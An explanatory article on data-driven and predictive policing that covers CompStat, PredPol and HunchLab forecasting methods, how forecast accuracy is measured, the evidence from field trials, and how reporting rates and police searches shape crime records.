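# Data-driven and intelligence-led policing: does it reduce crime, and what goes wrong when crime data and police deployment shape each other?

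## What are data-driven, intelligence-led and predictive policing?

Data-driven policing is any use of crime records and other data to decide how to deploy police resources. The term covers a sergeant who counts last month's burglaries by street before assigning patrols, an analyst who traces the links between members of a drug gang, and software that ranks every block in a city by its predicted crime that night. Police forces in the United States, Britain and Australia began using these methods seriously in the 1990s, when crime was high, governments wanted more for their money and computers had made records easy to search and map. Supporters argue that a force with limited staff prevents more crime by sending officers where crime is concentrated. Critics reply that the records reflect police activity as well as crime, so a force that follows them may keep returning to the same neighbourhoods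 and people.

Intelligence-led policing is a way of running a police force in which police use analysis of crime and offenders to set priorities. In *Intelligence-led Policing*, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe (2003) defined it as the use of criminal intelligence analysis as an "objective decision-making tool" for reducing crime through police work and outside partnerships based on evidence. His later definition, which Khalfa and Hardyns (2023) adopt in their review of the field, *'Led by intelligence'*, gives priority to crime hot spots, repeat victims, prolific offenders and criminal groups. Khalfa and Hardyns stress that this is a framework within which each force still has to choose its own tactics.

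Predictive policing means using statistical models to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, and acting on the forecast. RAND, an American research institute, defined the term slightly more broadly in its 2013 guide *Predictive Policing*, to include statistical methods for solving past crimes.

In practice these approaches overlap, and a crime map can guide any of them. Suppose a map marks a town's hot spots, which are small places, such as street blocks, with an unusually high number of crimes. A commander who sends extra patrols there is doing hot spots policing. An intelligence unit can use the same map in a briefing alongside a list of active burglars. A forecaster can treat it as a simple prediction that next month will resemble last month. The Police Foundation (2017), a British policing charity, describes predictive policing as derived from hot spots policing, and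 RAND found that nearly every predictive method had an older manual counterpart. For instance, analysts had long assumed that a recent burglary raised the risk of another next door, and the newer models estimate by how much.

### CompStat and the weekly meeting

The New York City Police Department built the best-known early system in 1994. Until then it had compiled crime statistics only every six months. The new commissioner, William Bratton, demanded weekly counts of major crimes, and his deputy Jack Maple had precinct commanders hand in the figures on floppy disks. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, staff loaded the figures into an ordinary commercial database and, within a year, were also spending 20 minutes a day sticking pins into a paper map.

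The system, called CompStat, centred on regular meetings where senior officers went through the latest figures and maps with each area's commander, who had to explain the trends, describe the response, and later account for the results. The Bureau of Justice Assistance (2013), part of the US Justice Department, lists its four components as timely and accurate information, rapid deployment, effective tactics and "relentless follow-up". Precinct commanders gained more say over strategy and became personally responsible for the numbers. Henry, in *Managing Crime and Quality of Life Using Compstat*, calls the result highly effective. Scholars still dispute how much of New York's fall in crime CompStat explains, and the pressure of the meetings gave commanders a motive to tamper with the figures.

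CompStat spread quickly. Ratcliffe records that police in New South Wales modelled their Operations and Crime Reviews on it, and Bratton took it with him to Los Angeles when he became chief of police there in 2002.

### Britain's intelligence model

British forces began using data by a different route, through detectives and their files. *Forward to the Past*, a critical history by a former police officer, traces the modern system to 1967, when forces moving to a new patrol scheme called unit beat policing also created the post of collator. The collator gathered and assessed the information that patrol officers brought in.

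In 1993 the Audit Commission, which checked how public services in England and Wales spent their money, pushed for a more systematic approach to policing. Kirby (1993) reported in *The Independent* on the commission's study, which urged forces to give up "fire brigade" policing, in which officers rush from one call to the next, and to invest in intelligence and crime prevention. The commission also argued that police would achieve more by concentrating on criminals than on crimes, because a small share of offenders commits a disproportionate share of offences.

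By 2000 these ideas had become the National Intelligence Model, a standard way for British forces to set their priorities. It had four elements: targeting active offenders, managing crime and disorder hot spots, investigating linked series of crimes, and prevention with local partners. Only the first and third are traditional detective work, so the model could also accommodate the kind of crime mapping used in New York.

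The interviews and archives used in *Forward to the Past* suggest that the National Intelligence Model had little effect on everyday operations, and that police forces put more effort into collecting knowledge than into using it. In 2001 government inspectors found that many intelligence staff in Northamptonshire did not know the model's definition of intelligence-led policing.

### Ratcliffe's 3-i model

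Ratcliffe's account of how intelligence-led policing should work has become the standard one, and the Danish national police have adopted his definition in their doctrine. In his "3-i" model, intelligence analysts interpret the criminal environment and influence decision-makers, whose decisions should then have an impact on that environment.

Analysts first *interpret* the criminal environment. They find a pattern in raw data, such as a list of burglary reports, work out what it means, and turn that into a product someone can act on. They then *influence* decision-makers, which involves finding out who in the organisation can do something and persuading that person. Finally, the decision-makers have an *impact* on the criminal environment through patrols, arrests or changes to the place itself. A decision-maker may be a chief constable, a new recruit on the beat, or someone outside the police,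 such as a housing official who can replace the locks on an estate.

The process can fail at any step. An analyst may misread the data. A commander may have a sound briefing on a criminal group but not act on it, because money is short, the press is interested in something else or the community would object. Officers may act without effect. Ratcliffe thought analysts' influence on commanders was especially weak, and blamed many intelligence failures on analysts who could not "sell" their product or commanders who did not see its value. *Intelligence-Led Policing in Practice*, a study of analysts' experience, notes that the model describes how a police organisation should work to be truly intelligence-led, not necessarily how any organisation works now.

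### From crime maps to PredPol

Bratton is also a link between CompStat and forecasting. By 2008 he was speaking publicly about the Los Angeles police's use of predictive analytics to anticipate gang violence, and he worked with Justice Department officials to develop the idea. The department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, held two symposiums on predictive policing, in Los Angeles in November 2009 and in Providence, Rhode Island, in June 2010. Vendors immediately began offering products. PredPol, software that police in Santa Cruz and Los Angeles used, drew the most attention.

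According to RAND, the software sent officers to a parking garage because thieves had recently been breaking into cars there, and two suspects were arrested. News coverage often implied that the software could foresee individual crimes, and these arrests were a favourite example.

At a 2024 workshop held by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, the law professor Andrew Ferguson described three early designs for predictive policing (*Place-Based Predictive Policing*, 2025). The first borrowed from seismology and treated some property crimes as likely to set off "aftershocks" nearby. It marked boxes of 500 by 500 feet on a map and did not use arrest data. The second combined past crimes with the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. The third identified physical features that attract crime, such as petrol stations that stay open late. Many of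 the early programmes have since ended or changed, and several speakers noted that few people now use the term "predictive policing". Forecasting continues, however, within the ordinary software that police forces buy.

### Forecasts about places and scores for people

A place-based forecast estimates the risk of crime in a small area over a given period, and police usually respond with visible patrols. These forecasts rely on the well-supported observation that offenders tend to repeat the kinds of crime that have worked for them, close to the same places and times. RAND researchers judged that this reasoning best fits offences between strangers, such as burglary, robbery and theft, and fits vice and violence within relationships much less well.

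A person score estimates how likely a named individual is to commit a crime or become a victim of one. Older instruments add up known risk factors, while newer ones use a statistical model to turn the same factors into a percentage. The response is directed at that individual, for example through surveillance or more visits from a probation officer. An error in a place forecast wastes a patrol and may bring extra stops for everyone who lives nearby, while an error in a person score affects one person, who may never learn that the score exists. The two also need different evidence, because a fall in burglary on forecast streets does not show whether a list of likely offenders was any good.

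### One burglary, from the call to the patrol

In an invented example, a family comes home at six in the evening, finds the back door forced and a laptop gone, and phones the police. A call handler logs the address. An officer visits, classifies the offence as a residential burglary and files a report. Nobody saw the burglar, so the report says the burglary happened between eight in the morning and six in the evening.

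The burglary is now a recorded crime, meaning a crime that appears in police records, which don't include every crime that happens. It is also a reported incident, because the victims told the police about it. If they hadn't called, the database would have no record of the burglary. If an officer had searched a car and found drugs, that would be a discovered incident, recorded only because the officer was there and chose to search.

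Overnight, the software plots the address on a map. The next morning, an analyst notices that this is the fourth burglary within three streets in a fortnight, all in daytime and through back doors. In a CompStat force, the area commander can expect a question about it at the next meeting. An intelligence unit would look for a likely suspect, perhaps a burglar with the same habits who has just left prison. A forecasting program would raise the expected burglary rate on those streets for some days.

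All three approaches may send a marked car to those streets between noon and four every day this week. RAND calls this a generic intervention. RAND expected better results, at higher cost, from responses that fit the particular problem, such as fixing the broken gate that lets anyone into the alley behind the houses.

On Wednesday the officers in the car stop a teenager and find cannabis, which adds another dot on the same few streets, this time because of the patrol. RAND describes the process as a cycle of data collection, analysis, police operations and criminals' response, after which the old data are out of date and the cycle starts again. If the drug arrest goes into the data used to choose next week's streets, the patrol has helped determine where police go next.

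### How researchers test whether it works

Police in Newcastle upon Tyne introduced unit beat policing in March 1967, and its backers credited it with an 8.3% fall in recorded crime. One critic called the figures spurious. Even accurate figures would not have shown that the scheme caused the fall, since crime might have fallen that year anyway.

To deal with that problem, researchers need a control group of similar places or people that do not receive the new treatment. In a randomised trial, the treatment is assigned at random. If commanders chose, they would pick the worst streets, and the groups would not be comparable. Random assignment spreads the differences between streets roughly evenly across the groups, including differences that nobody has thought to measure. In one experiment in Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned small zones of the city to one of four conditions.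 In some zones officers were only told about the crime forecast, some zones received a marked car, some received an unmarked car, and in the control zones policing went on as usual.

Chance still affects the results, because crime counts rise and fall for no particular reason. A result is conventionally called statistically significant if a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the treatment had no effect. Statistical significance doesn't measure how large the effect is or whether it is worth the money.

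Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose patrols cut burglary by a fifth. In a small trial, the control streets might expect 10 burglaries and the patrolled streets 8. Chance typically moves counts this small up or down by about three, so the trial would find a significant difference less than one time in ten. With 1,000 expected burglaries against 800, a trial would almost always detect the difference. Police research does face this problem. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that the fall in property crime in Philadelphia's marked-car zones came to three crimes over three months in three patrolled grids. A non-significant result in a trial of that size is therefore weak evidence that the patrols failed.

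Police presence can also cause displacement, a shift of crime to another place or time. If burglaries fall from 10 to 7 on the patrolled streets but rise from 20 to 22 on the surrounding streets, the town has one fewer burglary, not three. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, is a fall in crime near the policed place or after the patrol has left, perhaps because offenders do not know exactly where or when the police will be. If a study uses neighbouring streets as its control group, displacement raises crime there and makes the patrols look more effective than they are, while diffusion lowers crime there and makes them look less effective.

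At the same workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London described a review he and colleagues had done of place-based predictive policing. The top grade was only for randomised field tests of police action that accounted for crime displacement. Of the 161 studies they found, 155 were retrospective. These studies ran a model on old records and counted how many past crimes fell inside the forecast areas, which measures the forecast's accuracy but not whether sending officers there would have prevented any crime.

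## How do forecasting systems turn crime records into patrol locations, and how accurate are they?

Place-based forecasting software starts with a table of recorded crimes that gives the date, time, type and address of each. It converts the addresses to coordinates, lays a grid over the town, scores each cell and picks the few cells with the highest scores. A supervisor gives patrol officers a map of these cells at the start of a shift. Systems differ mainly in how they compute the scores.

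*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the method behind PredPol, which the researchers tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Every hour, the police records system sent new reports of the chosen crime types to a remote server, which used a Google service to look up their coordinates. At 4 a.m. each day, the program re-estimated its model from the previous 365 days of crime and scored every 150-by-150-metre cell. The top 20 cells in each police division for each 12-hour shift appeared on a map that commanders printed for roll call. In Los Angeles, officers had instructions to spend their free time in those cells.

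Some of these choices have no right answer. The researchers made the cells the size of a city block in one Los Angeles division, and they call their choice of 365 days subjective. Small cells fit more tightly around past crimes, but officers find many tiny places harder to patrol than a few larger ones. Address errors also matter when a cell is only 150 metres wide. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), by the US news outlet The Markup, reports that Google's service sometimes put a crime hundreds or thousands of feet from where other services put it, so the reporters checked hundreds of locations by hand.

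### Kernel density estimation

Crime analysts often use kernel density estimation (KDE) to turn past crime locations into a smooth map of crime density. The program places a small hill, called a kernel, on the location of each past crime and adds up the heights of the hills at every point on the map. Density is high where crimes lie close together because their hills overlap.

The width of the hills, called the bandwidth, can change which houses score highest. Suppose burglars have hit three houses on a long street, at 0, 100 and 600 metres from one end. Each hill is 1 unit high at the burgled house and slopes evenly down to zero 200 metres away. An unburgled house at 50 metres scores 0.75 from each of the two nearest hills, or 1.5 in total, while the burgled house at 600 metres scores 1. If the analyst narrows the hills so that they reach zero 40 metres away, the house at 50 metres scores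 0 and the three burgled houses tie at 1.

Plain KDE ignores when crimes happened, so a burglary from eleven months ago counts as much as one from yesterday unless the analyst excludes older crimes. A map based on the past few weeks shows a new series of burglaries quickly, but it also reacts to chance clusters. A map based on a year of data is less affected by chance but slower to show new patterns.

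### The self-exciting model behind PredPol

PredPol's model combines long and short memory in one formula. It is a self-exciting point process, the formal version of the earthquake-aftershock idea, in which each crime raises the expected rate of crime nearby for a while. Researchers also call it ETAS, for "epidemic-type aftershock sequence". For each box, the formula is:

expected crimes per day = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω·exp(−ω × days since that crime)

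Here μ is the background rate of the box, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. This 2015 version counts only crimes in the same box, so a burglary doesn't raise the score of the box next door.

Suppose a box has μ = 0.02, a background rate of one burglary every 50 days, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.027, which raises the rate to about 0.047. The box now ranks above a quiet one across town with a constant rate of 0.04. Its rate falls below 0.04 shortly after the fourth day, and by the fifth day the addition has shrunk to 0.018 and the rate is about 0.038. If there is a second burglary on the fourth day, the rate one day later is about 0.065, well above the quiet box's.

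Even at a rate of 0.065 burglaries a day, the box has a 94% chance of having none on a given day. A model of this kind can therefore rank boxes correctly and still send officers to places where, on almost every visit, no burglary happens.

Nobody can observe which crimes set off others, so the program estimates this. It starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to divide responsibility for each crime between earlier crimes and the background. In the example, a second burglary one day after the first would occur when the rate was 0.047, of which 0.027 came from the first burglary. The program would therefore attribute 58% of the second burglary to the first and 42% to the background. It then re-estimates the parameters from these shares. The new θ is the average share of a crime attributed to earlier crimes, the new ω is one divided by the average gap between linked crimes, and the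 new μ for each box is its number of background crimes per day. The program repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A θ of 0.3 therefore means that the program attributes three crimes in ten to earlier ones, and an ω of 0.1 means that the average gap between linked crimes is ten days. As long as θ is below 1, each chain of aftershocks dies out. The model does not account for the possibility that police also break a chain.

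PredPol's formula uses only incident records and no information about residents. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), a mathematical study of how patrols can distort such forecasts, points out that PredPol in effect predicts where people will report incidents or officers will discover them, which may differ from where crime happens.

George Mohler and colleagues tested the model against police crime analysts, who chose their own 20 boxes per shift by their usual methods. In the Kent test, which ran for 58 days in early 2013, officers received neither set of boxes, so patrols could not affect the score. Across the tests in Kent and Los Angeles, the model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. The two methods mostly picked different places, with only 9% to 14% of boxes overlapping. Mohler and his colleague Jeffrey Brantingham founded PredPol, so replication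 by others matters. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018) reports one such test, covering a tenth of the grid cells in Bogotá over four weeks, in which a self-exciting model predicted more crimes than plain KDE.

### HunchLab and machine learning

Police in Philadelphia tested a different product, HunchLab, developed by a local company called Azavea. HunchLab divided the city into cells of 500 by 500 feet, about the same size as PredPol's, and scored them with a machine-learning method called gradient boosting (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020, *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*).

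Gradient boosting builds a forecast out of many decision trees. A decision tree predicts crime in a cell through a series of questions, such as whether the cell had a theft in the past fortnight and whether it lies near a bus stop. HunchLab built one tree from several years of crime records to predict whether each cell would have a crime, then added several hundred more, each correcting the mistakes of those before it. Too many trees could fit chance patterns in the old records, so the program tested its predictions on records it had held back to decide how many trees to keep. It then converted the scores into an expected number of crimes for each cell and marked the highest cells on the map.

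HunchLab took many more inputs than PredPol:

- crime counts over six periods, from the past 28 days to the past 364, and recent trends over 3, 7 and 14 days
- the density of schools, hospitals, bus stops, subway entrances and police stations, or the distance to them
- population and housing density, household income, rent, vacant houses and residents' age
- the police shift, day of the week and time of year

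HunchLab could also use the weather and events such as football matches, though it didn't in Philadelphia. It built a separate model for each type of crime. After Azavea sold HunchLab to ShotSpotter (now SoundThinking) in 2018, the files that recorded which inputs mattered in each model were no longer available. Ratcliffe and colleagues therefore could not tell how much household income affected the forecasts, or whether the long list of inputs made them more accurate than forecasts from crime counts alone.

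### Two scores for a forecast

Researchers usually grade these maps with the prediction accuracy index (PAI), which is the share of crimes falling in the forecast area divided by that area's share of the territory:

PAI = (n/N) ÷ (a/A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the forecast area, N the number in the whole territory, a the size of the forecast area and A the size of the whole territory. Boxes placed at random would score about 1 on average. If a forecast covers 5% of a town and 20 of the month's 100 burglaries fall inside it, its PAI is 20% / 5% = 4.

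The prediction efficiency index (PEI) divides that PAI by the highest PAI achievable with the same amount of area. The areas cancel out, so the PEI equals n divided by n*, where n* is the largest number of crimes that an area of that size could have captured. If the best 5% of the town, chosen with hindsight, contained 50 burglaries, the forecast that caught 20 has a PEI of 0.4.

The predictive accuracy index (PAI) divides the share of crime a forecast captures by the share of the area it marks, which favours small forecasts. The worst few cells usually have much more crime per acre than the next few, so adding cells captures more crime but lowers the PAI. A map that marks 0.1% of a city and captures 1% of its crime scores 10, even though it misses the other 99%.

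In a 2017 forecasting contest run by the National Institute of Justice, the winner often depended on which accuracy measure was used. Amstat News (2018) reports that contestants received five years of records of calls to the police in Portland, Oregon. They had to forecast four categories of call over periods from one week to three months, and submit their maps before the forecast period began. The institute gave separate prizes for the PAI and for a version of the PEI. Among small businesses, for example, Tamer Zone had the best PAI for all calls over each of the five periods, but never the best PEI.

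The two measures would have ranked the entrants identically if everyone had marked the same amount of area on the same grid, but entrants had some freedom over both the area and the grid. Mohler and Porter, in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, rotated the grid to the angle that scored best, trained their model to maximise the PAI directly, and used the smallest cells the rules allowed, equal in area to a 250-foot square. Their entry won nine of the 20 PAI categories in its class. A police force would have to check whether officers could patrol such a map.

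### Philadelphia: twice as good as chance

The Philadelphia experiment mainly tested patrols, but its five control districts, where police had no access to the forecasts, also allow a good test of HunchLab's accuracy. In the other districts, patrols might have prevented some of the crimes that HunchLab had correctly forecast.

For 90 days in the summer of 2015, HunchLab picked three cells in each district for the shift from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. A cell is little more than a city block, and many of the streets are one-way, so a patrol car can't stay inside it. The researchers therefore counted crimes in the three cells and in every cell touching them. In the control districts, this combined area covered 6.8% of the territory on average and contained 68 of the 489 property crimes (13.9%), for a PAI of about 2. In the winter phase, which covered violent crime in the evening and at night, 24 of 176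 crimes fell in 5.1% of the area, for a PAI of about 2.7.

HunchLab did better than chance, but about 86% of crimes happened outside the areas it marked. The ratio for property crime ranged from about 1.3 to about 6 across districts, though the high figure is based on only eight crimes.

Ratcliffe and colleagues report far higher figures for the three cells without their neighbours. The average PAI for property crime ranged from 8 in one control district to 25 in another. Part of the difference is real, because the software picked those cells for having the highest expected crime. But the method of calculation also makes the figures unstable. The researchers calculated a PAI for each district on each day and then averaged the days. Suppose three cells cover 0.5% of a district and one crime occurs in the district during the shift. The PAI for that day is 200 if the crime falls in a forecast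 cell and 0 if it doesn't. One hit in 16 such days gives an average of 12.5, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a day's score from the average) of about 48. The standard deviations in the experiment ranged from 16 to 51 and were about twice the average or more in every district.

The average PAI excludes the days with no property crime in the district, about 40% of all days, because calculating a PAI for them would require dividing by zero. The average therefore doesn't reflect the days when a patrol car sent to the forecast cells would have had no property crime to prevent.

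The average PEI in the five districts was between 0.18 and 0.33, which suggests that the cells the software chose captured roughly a quarter of the crime that the best possible cells would have captured. These averages may be unreliable, because PEI by definition cannot exceed 1, yet the spread reported for three of the districts is too wide for scores between 0 and 1 with those averages. The calculation must therefore have produced a PEI above 1 on some days.

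The experiment also restricted HunchLab. The software had to choose three cells in every district, when it would normally have put more of them in the busiest districts. It also had to vary its choices slightly, because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same block every day was boring. The recorded crime times were imprecise too, because victims of property crime are usually absent when it happens and the researchers had to use the time of the report. A noon burglary reported at six would count as an evening crime and fall outside the test.

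### Plainfield: 23,631 forecasts

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. In 2023, The Markup published the most detailed outside check of the company's forecasts, using data from Plainfield, New Jersey, a town of about 54,000 people. The reporters found the forecasts on an unsecured server and obtained crime reports and patrol logs through a public records request.

Plainfield was a good place to test the forecasts because its police had bought the software but hardly used it. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, Geolitica issued 23,760 forecasts for the town. Officers entered the box during the forecast period in only 129 cases, and officials said those visits were coincidental. The reporters excluded these cases because the company argued that a police visit could prevent the crime, and analysed the other 23,631. They counted a forecast as correct if someone reported a crime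 of the predicted type inside the box during the forecast period. They enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet across to allow for imprecise addresses.

Fewer than 100 of the forecasts were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault (32 of 5,722 forecasts) and 0.1% for burglary. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the news story about the analysis, quotes a Plainfield police captain, David Guarino, who doubted that the department had used the system much, "if at all". Geolitica did not respond to the findings or repeated requests for comment. SoundThinking, which was hiring Geolitica's engineers and taking over its customers, said it had not bought the forecasting code.

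The success rate per forecast is a harsh measure, though, because the rate was low mostly because the software marked many boxes and the crimes were rare. It issued 80 forecasts a day in a town that recorded 336 crimes of the forecast types in 297 days, little more than one a day. Even if every crime had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4%.

The share of crimes that the software anticipated is more informative: 34 of the 336, or 10%. That is better than random placement, because even at the enlarged size, the boxes active at any one time covered less than a tenth of Plainfield's six square miles, and only some of them were for the right type of crime. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts blindly at a map.

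Random placement is a weak comparison, however, because officers who work in a town for a while learn where crime is common. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions. A more useful comparison, which The Markup did not make, would have been with boxes that an analyst drew from the previous year's crime map.

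Ferguson, the law professor, objected to the timing, since each forecast covered a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes and PredPol had promised to put officers in the right place at the right time. The results may understate the software's accuracy, because a forecast would count as a failure if a robbery happened inside the box but the victim never reported it. Plainfield is also a small place to judge from, and the company had warned Elgin that the software might work less well where there was little crime.

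### Chicago: what "90% accuracy" meant

In 2022 Victor Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published forecasts that looked far better. They divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet across and recorded whether violent or property crime occurred in each tile each day. A program then tested about 2.6 billion possible links, checking for each pair of tiles and each delay up to 60 days whether events in one tile helped predict events in the other. A further step weighted the useful links and combined them into a risk score for each tile about a week ahead. Unlike PredPol's formula, the method lets a crime on one side of the city affect the forecast on the other, and it found predictive links between tiles several miles apart.

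The model's average "area under the curve", or AUC, was about 90%. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen tile and day with a crime than to a randomly chosen tile and day without one. Random guessing would score 50%, so 90% is a good result, but it does not mean that nine in ten forecasts come true. A University of Chicago press release reported the figure as "about 90% accuracy" in predicting crimes a week in advance.

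In the Chicago data, a tile had a property crime on about 7% of days. Rotaru and colleagues report that the model can catch 78% of crimes while raising a false alarm on just under 20% of days without one. At roughly these rates, if 70 of 1,000 combinations of tile and day had a crime, the model would flag 55 of the 70 correctly and about 180 of the other 930 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. With the most favourable setting, the study reports that 43% of flags for property crime and 46% for violent crime in Chicago were correct. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are right, would be a poor guide here, because forecasting "no crime" everywhere on every day would score about 93%.

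Even 43% is far above Plainfield's 0.1%, but the two tests were very different. Chicago's tiles had about four times the area of PredPol's boxes. The Chicago study counted a flag as correct if a crime occurred within a day either side of the forecast date, left out tiles with a crime on fewer than 5% of days, and included common offences such as theft.

Rotaru and colleagues also ran their method on the Portland data and beat the best contest entries in 119 of 120 comparisons. But the contestants had submitted their maps before the crimes happened, while the Chicago team had the results available when it built its model. Many of the team's PEI scores are close to 1, but they can't be compared with Philadelphia's because the team measured each forecast against the best that the same algorithm could achieve.

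The researchers also used the model to simulate a 10% rise in crime. Predicted arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones, which they took as a sign that police under pressure shift resources towards the better-off. They inferred this from arrests because they had no direct data on where officers were. They also warned that police could misuse their forecasts. According to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of how people interpret evidence of bias in the tool, no police department had deployed it by then.

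### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* (2025) presents a statistical model whose internal relationships researchers can inspect, and reports that it predicts about as well as the "black-box" methods in common use. If that holds elsewhere, police forces would lose little accuracy by choosing a system they can explain.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol's formula with two versions of KDE, one with a month of crime history and one with a year or more. On each of 300 simulated days, each method assigned officers to neighbourhoods, where each officer had an independent 50% chance of detecting any given crime. Crimes that officers detected or residents reported went into the data for the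 next day's forecast.

The researchers repeated this in eight settings, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from residents, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and KDE with one month of history did worst in six. By the last day, KDE with the longer history led in six. By then each method relied partly on records from its own patrols, so accuracy at the start of a contract may not last.

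The simulation measures detection by officers already in the neighbourhood, not whether a method marks the right block in advance. It also leaves out deterrence. It is better evidence of how the methods compare than of how well any of them would work in Baltimore.

### Why an accurate forecast may not prevent crime

Even a forecast much better than any of these might not reduce crime. To prevent a crime, officers must go to the place, be there at the right time and do something that changes what an offender does. *A Fuzzy Logic Framework for Community-Aware Crime Hotspot Detection* (2026) similarly argues that the effect of hot spot software on crime depends on how institutions respond once a model has identified a risky place.

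Few crimes occur in a small box over a few hours, which limits how many a patrol can prevent. In Philadelphia's control districts, 68 property crimes occurred in the forecast areas over 450 shifts, or one every six or seven shifts. A patrol car that prevented all of them would prevent one property crime per 50 hours or so on duty, and real patrols prevent only some. Marking smaller boxes can raise the PAI while leaving even less crime to prevent in each box.

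The places with the most crime are also not necessarily the places where a patrol prevents the most crime. Suppose one block is expected to have ten assaults a month, nearly all behind closed doors between people who live together, and a passing police car prevents 5% of them. Another block is expected to have five thefts from parked cars, and the police car prevents 40%. A force following a perfect forecast would send the car to the first block, where it would prevent half a crime a month, instead of the second, where it would prevent two. To choose correctly, the force would need to know the effect of a patrol in each place, which none of the accuracy scores measures.

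A forecast can also be accurate because it repeats what officers already know. If they regularly patrol the three worst corners in town, software that marks those corners will score well without changing where they patrol. Forecasts can add something only when they are correct and officers would not have made them themselves. Comparing software with analysts, as in Kent, is therefore more useful than comparing it with chance.

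A patrol that scares off a burglar makes the forecast look wrong, because no burglary enters the records and the box counts as a miss. If the officers make a drug arrest instead, the new record can make the same forecast look better. Neither outcome shows whether the forecast was right, so accuracy tests need unpatrolled places like the Philadelphia control districts.

Wrong forecasts waste police time and can also cause harm. The criminologist David Weisburd, who reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders and approved of its ideas, told The Markup that sending police to places where crimes don't occur is "a destructive issue", because contact with police can be harmful.

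An accurate map can also guide measures other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts studied aggravated assaults using risk terrain modelling, a method that relates crime to features of the surroundings, and found that many occurred on vacant lots. A local housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces.

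## What do crime figures measure, and how does police action change them?

Accuracy scores for forecasting software are based on recorded crimes, because nobody has a list of all the crimes that happen. Police never learn of some crimes, and they do not record all the crimes they do learn of. If victims report 41 of 100 burglaries and officers record nine in ten of those reports, the database will contain about 37 of the 100. Police work affects both how many crimes police learn of and how many they record, so the number of recorded crimes can change even when the number of crimes committed stays the same.

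### How many crimes victims report

Governments estimate unreported crime by asking people directly. The US National Crime Victimization Survey interviews a national sample of households about crimes in the previous six months and asks whether the police found out. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, the Justice Department's annual report on the survey, give these reporting rates:

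| Offence | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

Car theft is often reported, partly because insurers usually want a police report before they pay. Victims who don't report a crime may fear reprisals, expect the police to do nothing, or consider the matter private or trivial. In 2024, police learned of 22% of violent crimes against people aged 12 to 17 and 58% of those against people aged 65 or older. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019), a law review article, cites research suggesting that people with a poor opinion of their local police are less likely to report crimes they witness.

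The changes in the robbery and rape figures may reflect sampling error, since victims are unlikely to have become so much more willing to report robbery, or so much less willing to report rape, in one year. The Justice Department was testing a new questionnaire in 2024 and gave the old one, which produced these rates, to only half the sample, about 69,000 households. Halving a sample widens the margin of error by about 40%, and few people in any sample have been robbed or raped in the past six months. The rates for car theft, burglary and other theft barely moved.

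The new questionnaire also produced higher crime estimates. For 2024, the old version gave 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report 138.0 for the same year from the new version, or about 128 without vandalism, which the old total left out. The survey's estimates therefore depend on how interviewers ask about crime, and the number of unreported crimes is less certain than the table suggests. Reporting rates from the new questionnaire for 2025 are due in 2027.

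Crimes reported to police must also be recorded before they appear in police figures. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) gives a survey estimate of 8.9 serious violent crimes per 1,000 people aged 12 or over in 2024, of which 5.3 came to the attention of police. Police recorded 3.7 per 1,000 residents. The gap between 5.3 and 3.7 is not necessarily crime that officers failed to record, because the survey figure could plausibly be as low as 4.1 and its population excludes young children. In 2020, the recorded rate was higher than the reported rate, at 3.8 compared with 2.8. This can happen because police records also cover murders, robberies of businesses, and crimes against children under 12 and homeless people, none of which the survey counts.

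### Crimes that victims report and crimes that officers find

Burglaries and car thefts are mostly reported incidents, so their number in the database follows the number of victims who call.

Most drug possession offences enter the records because officers discover them, so the count depends on how many people officers search and whom they pick. Suppose one young man in five carries cannabis in each of two districts, and officers search 50 young men a month in one and 10 in the other. On average, the records will show ten possession offences a month in the first district and two in the second. A crime map based on those records would show more drug crime in the first district only because officers searched more people there.

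Police decisions affect the figures for many offences more than they do for burglary, but less than for drug possession. An officer who sees a scuffle outside a bar can arrest two people for assault or send them both home. Crime forecasts also depend on which database they use. Richardson and colleagues mention a satirical map of "white collar crime risk zones", published by The New Inquiry magazine in 2017, that used a financial regulator's records instead of the New York police's to forecast crime.

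### How crime can fall while records rise

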